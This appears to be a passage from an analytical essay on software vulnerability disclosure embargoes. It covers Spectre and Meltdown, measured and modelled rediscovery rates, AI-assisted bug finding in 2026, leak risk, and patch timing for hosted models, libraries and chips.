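The repair work revealed the flaws. Linux developers work in public, and their patches were the biggest clue, according to Willison's *How the industry-breaking Spectre bug stayed secret for seven months* (2018). One observer noticed that a change to how Linux handled memory looked like a security fix that someone was rushing to finish. In late December an AMD engineer mentioned "speculative references" in a public discussion. A week later somebody had a working attack, according to Microsoft's letter, quoted in SC Media's *Intel tells committee it followed industry standards with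 Spectre/Meltdown reveal*. Google (2018) published that day because press reports and growing speculation had made attacks more likely.

The Graz team found the flaw without any of these clues. It emailed Intel as soon as its attack worked, waited nine days for a reply and then learned that Intel already knew (The Verge, *Keeping Spectre Secret*, 2018). By then the embargo was six months old. If four university researchers could find the flaw, a well-funded intelligence service could have too. Intel had seen no sign of attacks, but a speaker at the Senate hearing pointed out that nobody had a way to detect them.

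Manion still called the process "reasonably successful", since major cloud and software companies had protected many users by the day of publication. But Manion thought the vendors had worried too much about preventing a leak and should have told more firms and the government. Manion accepted that this would have made a leak more likely, and concluded that cases with many parties need shorter embargoes.

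Microsoft already had a programme that warned approved governments five days before publication. For a flaw due to be published on 9 January, that warning would have gone out on 4 January, a day after the flaw leaked. An early warning timed to the planned publication date is of little use when a flaw leaks early.

### Rediscovery before AI

The Graz discovery is an example of rediscovery, in which independent parties find the same flaw. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, studied more than 200 vulnerabilities of the kind that governments keep for their own use. It estimated that outsiders independently found 5.7% of them per year (Herr and Ablon, 2017, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*).

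Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more rediscovery. In records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, two or more parties had reported the same one in 12.7% of cases. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In their first version, published that July, they had estimated that 15–20% of vulnerabilities were rediscovered within a year. They lowered the estimate after noticing that Google's testing software had generated many of the Chrome duplicates.

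RAND compared a private collection of flaws with what the public knew, while Herr and colleagues counted reports about popular products that many people were searching at once. A little-known library for reading sensor data probably has a lower rediscovery rate than Android.

Herr and colleagues also found that, for Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came in the first month after the original report. Perhaps a new feature or technique had led several people to examine the same code. This weakens the case for shorter embargoes, because much of the risk of rediscovery has passed by day 30.

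### Rediscovery with AI

Developers who handle reports for Linux saw a sharp change in 2026. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported in April that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) replied that kernel developers were getting duplicate reports within the few days it took them to accept a fix.

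In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* reports that the kernel's developers now require people to report AI-found bugs publicly. That August, OpenAI and Calif reported the same underlying flaw in PHP on the same day.

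These are first-hand accounts, but none gives the share of flaws that were found more than once. Maintainers also remember duplicate reports because such reports waste their time, and Linux is among the most closely examined programs in the world.

Two experiments from 2026 measured rediscovery, though not in the field. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave models the source files containing six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. GPT-5.5 also found one of the other target bugs while working on the wrong task. A good model therefore missed most of the flaws in a single attempt, even when given the right file.

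*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models that were not at the frontier could find vulnerabilities that AI had already found in real software. Repeated runs together found most of them, though no single run did. Four runs of a model found about 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities than one run, and dividing the same number of runs among different models found still more because the models missed different ones.

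Attackers can also pay for repeated runs, so a flaw that one model missed yesterday can't be assumed to stay secret for 90 days. But the researchers gave the models the vulnerable files, whereas a real attacker has to choose where to look in millions of lines of code. The results show that many flaws can be rediscovered, but not how soon.

### Rediscovery and leaks in numbers

In the absence of a measured rate, a simple model can show how much the length of an embargo might matter. Suppose others find a share *r* of flaws again within a year, and that the chance is the same every day. The share they find within *t* days is then

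1 − (1 − *r*)^(*t*/365).

The table applies this formula to RAND's 5.7% and two invented rates. The last column uses 216 days, the length of the Spectre and Meltdown embargo. All the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Found again within a year | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days | Within 216 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 8.2% | 16% | 34% |
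| 90% | 17% | 25% | 43% | 74% |

At RAND's rediscovery rate, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 prevents about one rediscovery per 100 flaws, which hardly justifies rushing a patch. At a yearly rate of 50%, the same cut prevents about ten. Anthropic's new deadline therefore makes more sense if AI has made rediscovery several times more common.

Shortening an embargo helps less if rediscoveries come early, as they did for Chrome and Android. Suppose others find 10% of flaws within 90 days, and 60% of those discoveries come in the first 30. Others would then find 6% of flaws during a 30-day embargo, compared with about 3.5% if the rate of discovery were constant. Only some of these rediscoveries endanger users, because many are made by researchers who report the flaw, as the Graz team did.

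The risk of a leak grows with the number of parties who know. For illustration, if each of 28 parties has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁸, or about 25%. CERT/CC's experience suggests that 1% is too high for most cases, since Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations CERT/CC had notified, across 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. The chances are not really independent either, because one public patch can reveal the flaw that every party is keeping secret.

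If 28 parties each have a 1% chance of leaking a flaw within 90 days, and the yearly rediscovery rate is 50%, the chance that the flaw leaks or is rediscovered in that time is about 36%. A 30-day embargo lowers this to 14% if the risk of a leak builds up evenly over the 90 days, but only to 29% if most leaks happen soon after a party hears of the flaw. In the second case, telling each party later would help more than publishing earlier. Manion similarly recommends that a coordinator notify vendors just before publication if their own policies allow only a short embargo.

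AI tools may create another way for secret flaws to leak. An open-source security worker writing on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) noted that maintainers use language models to write fixes and advisories for these flaws. The worker worried that if the companies behind the models train on the conversations, other users might find the same flaws more easily, but gave no example of this happening. Maintainers can avoid the risk by running a model on their own machines or using a service that agrees not to train on their data.

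### From a public fix to an attack

An attacker who learns of a flaw from a public patch still has to work out how to exploit it. As a historical comparison, the median time from finding a vulnerability to building a working exploit was 22 days in RAND's 2017 study, according to Federal Times. A maintainer who published a patch could usually expect to release the corrected version before serious attacks began.

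In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, shared a patch for cohttp, a library that handles web traffic for programs in the OCaml language, so that others could discuss it. The patch addressed a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker disguise a file's address so that a server hands over private files. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's account of what happened. Attempts to exploit such flaws normally took a few days to appear, so a release within a week or two was reasonable. This time, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that tried this kind of trick "within about ten minutes".

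Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were watching public code repositories. That is plausible, although websites receive many random path traversal probes, so some of the requests may have been unrelated to the patch. A failed probe is also much easier to produce than a reliable exploit for a difficult memory error. But Dan Lorenc's team, starting from only a rumour, used an AI model to find the PHP flaws in one night, so harder flaws may not stay secret for long either.

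### Whether publication speeds up repairs

Secrecy also delays fixes if vendors work more slowly without public pressure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to estimate that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, this would cut the median wait from 69 days to about 27.

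The study is good evidence that publicity gets vendors to act, but users are exposed in the meantime. It is also old, and vendors that now receive hundreds of reports of flaws found by AI may have no spare engineers to move to an urgent one.

Passing information along can also cause delay. *A Case Study on Software Vulnerability Coordination* (Ruohonen, Rauti and colleagues, 2020) measured how long more than 5,000 CVE identifiers took to appear in the US National Vulnerability Database after open-source projects obtained them through a public mailing list between 2008 and 2016. The year, the month, weekends and the pattern of contacts among the people involved strongly affected the delay, while the technical features of the vulnerability had weaker effects.

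Most of these flaws already had patches, so the study does not show how long vendors need to write one. It does suggest that some disclosure delays have little to do with technical difficulty. A longer embargo would not have helped with those delays, but more weekend staff might have.

A rough calculation shows when publishing without a patch might be worthwhile. Suppose a vendor needs *T* more days if the flaw stays private and *T*′ days if it becomes public. A share *m* of users can protect themselves once they hear of it, and there is a probability *q* that attackers already know. Silence then exposes the average user for *qT* days, and publication for (1 − *m*)*T*′ days. Publication is better if

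*qT* > (1 − *m*)*T*′.

If the vendor needs another 30 days either way and 20% of users can protect themselves, *q* has to exceed 80%. If publicity cuts the wait to 12 days, the threshold falls to 32%. If 80% of users can also protect themselves, for example by closing a network port, the threshold falls to 8%. The model overstates the danger of silence, because attackers who have a secret flaw usually attack fewer targets than those who learn of it from a public announcement. Even so, the availability of an easy mitigation matters about as much here as the rediscovery rate, which has been the main focus of the debate about deadlines.

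### What this means for a hosted model, a library and a chip

The provider of a hosted model seldom needs a long embargo for its own sake. If it repairs its servers in two days, the chance that someone else finds the flaw in that time is only about 0.4%, even if half of such flaws are rediscovered within a year. The main reason to wait longer is that other providers may have the same flaw, as with Whisper Leak, where the four named companies took two to four months. For flaws without a lasting repair, such as many jailbreaks, the provider can tell integrators early what to restrict while keeping the exact prompt private, and set a date to review that decision.

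A flaw in a software library is effectively no longer secret once the patch is public. The volunteers in the invented case should therefore write and test their patch in private, and publish it only when they release the corrected version. A week of public discussion before the release is no longer safe. An embargo of about 30 days is reasonable if they can finish by then, and a few extra days for the model company to fix its altered copy would add little risk of rediscovery. Linux's rule of reporting AI-found bugs in public suits a project with many full-time developers who can merge a fix within days. It would be more dangerous for a few volunteers who need a month.

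The case for a long embargo is strongest for chip flaws. Publication cannot speed up the manufacture of new silicon, and most users cannot change a driver or microcode themselves. The embargoes of four months for LeftoverLocals and seven months for Spectre and Meltdown were too short for some vendors. Cloud hosts, operating-system makers and infrastructure operators should still hear of the flaw early. The AI results from 2026 all concern software, so they do not show whether models can find flaws like Spectre equally fast. If models can, it will become very hard to keep such flaws secret for seven months.

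### Data that would settle the dispute

Vendors and finders already hold much of the missing evidence. For each flaw, a vendor could record when the first report arrived, when a second, independent report followed, and whether either finder used AI. Anthropic could publish such dates for the more than 5,000 flaws it has disclosed, including those maintainers already knew about. Researchers could then calculate separate rediscovery rates for popular and little-known software, and see whether most rediscoveries still come in the first month.

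Anthropic's change of policy also offers a way to compare the effects of a longer and a shorter deadline. Vendors that receive a report in the last weeks of 2026 will have the old deadline, and those that receive one in the first weeks of 2027 will have the shorter one. If the two groups of flaws are otherwise similar, differences in patching time, faulty patches and leaks would probably come from the deadline. To keep the groups similar, Anthropic would have to avoid holding back difficult reports until January or rushing them out in December.

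Attackers do not report the flaws they find, so researchers would have to detect these rediscoveries in other ways. They could run decoy servers with the affected software and record attacks before and after each patch becomes public. A decoy would have shown whether the probes that Madhavapeddy saw had started before the patch. The most dangerous rediscoveries would remain the hardest to count, because a decoy would miss an attacker who uses a secret flaw against only a few chosen targets.
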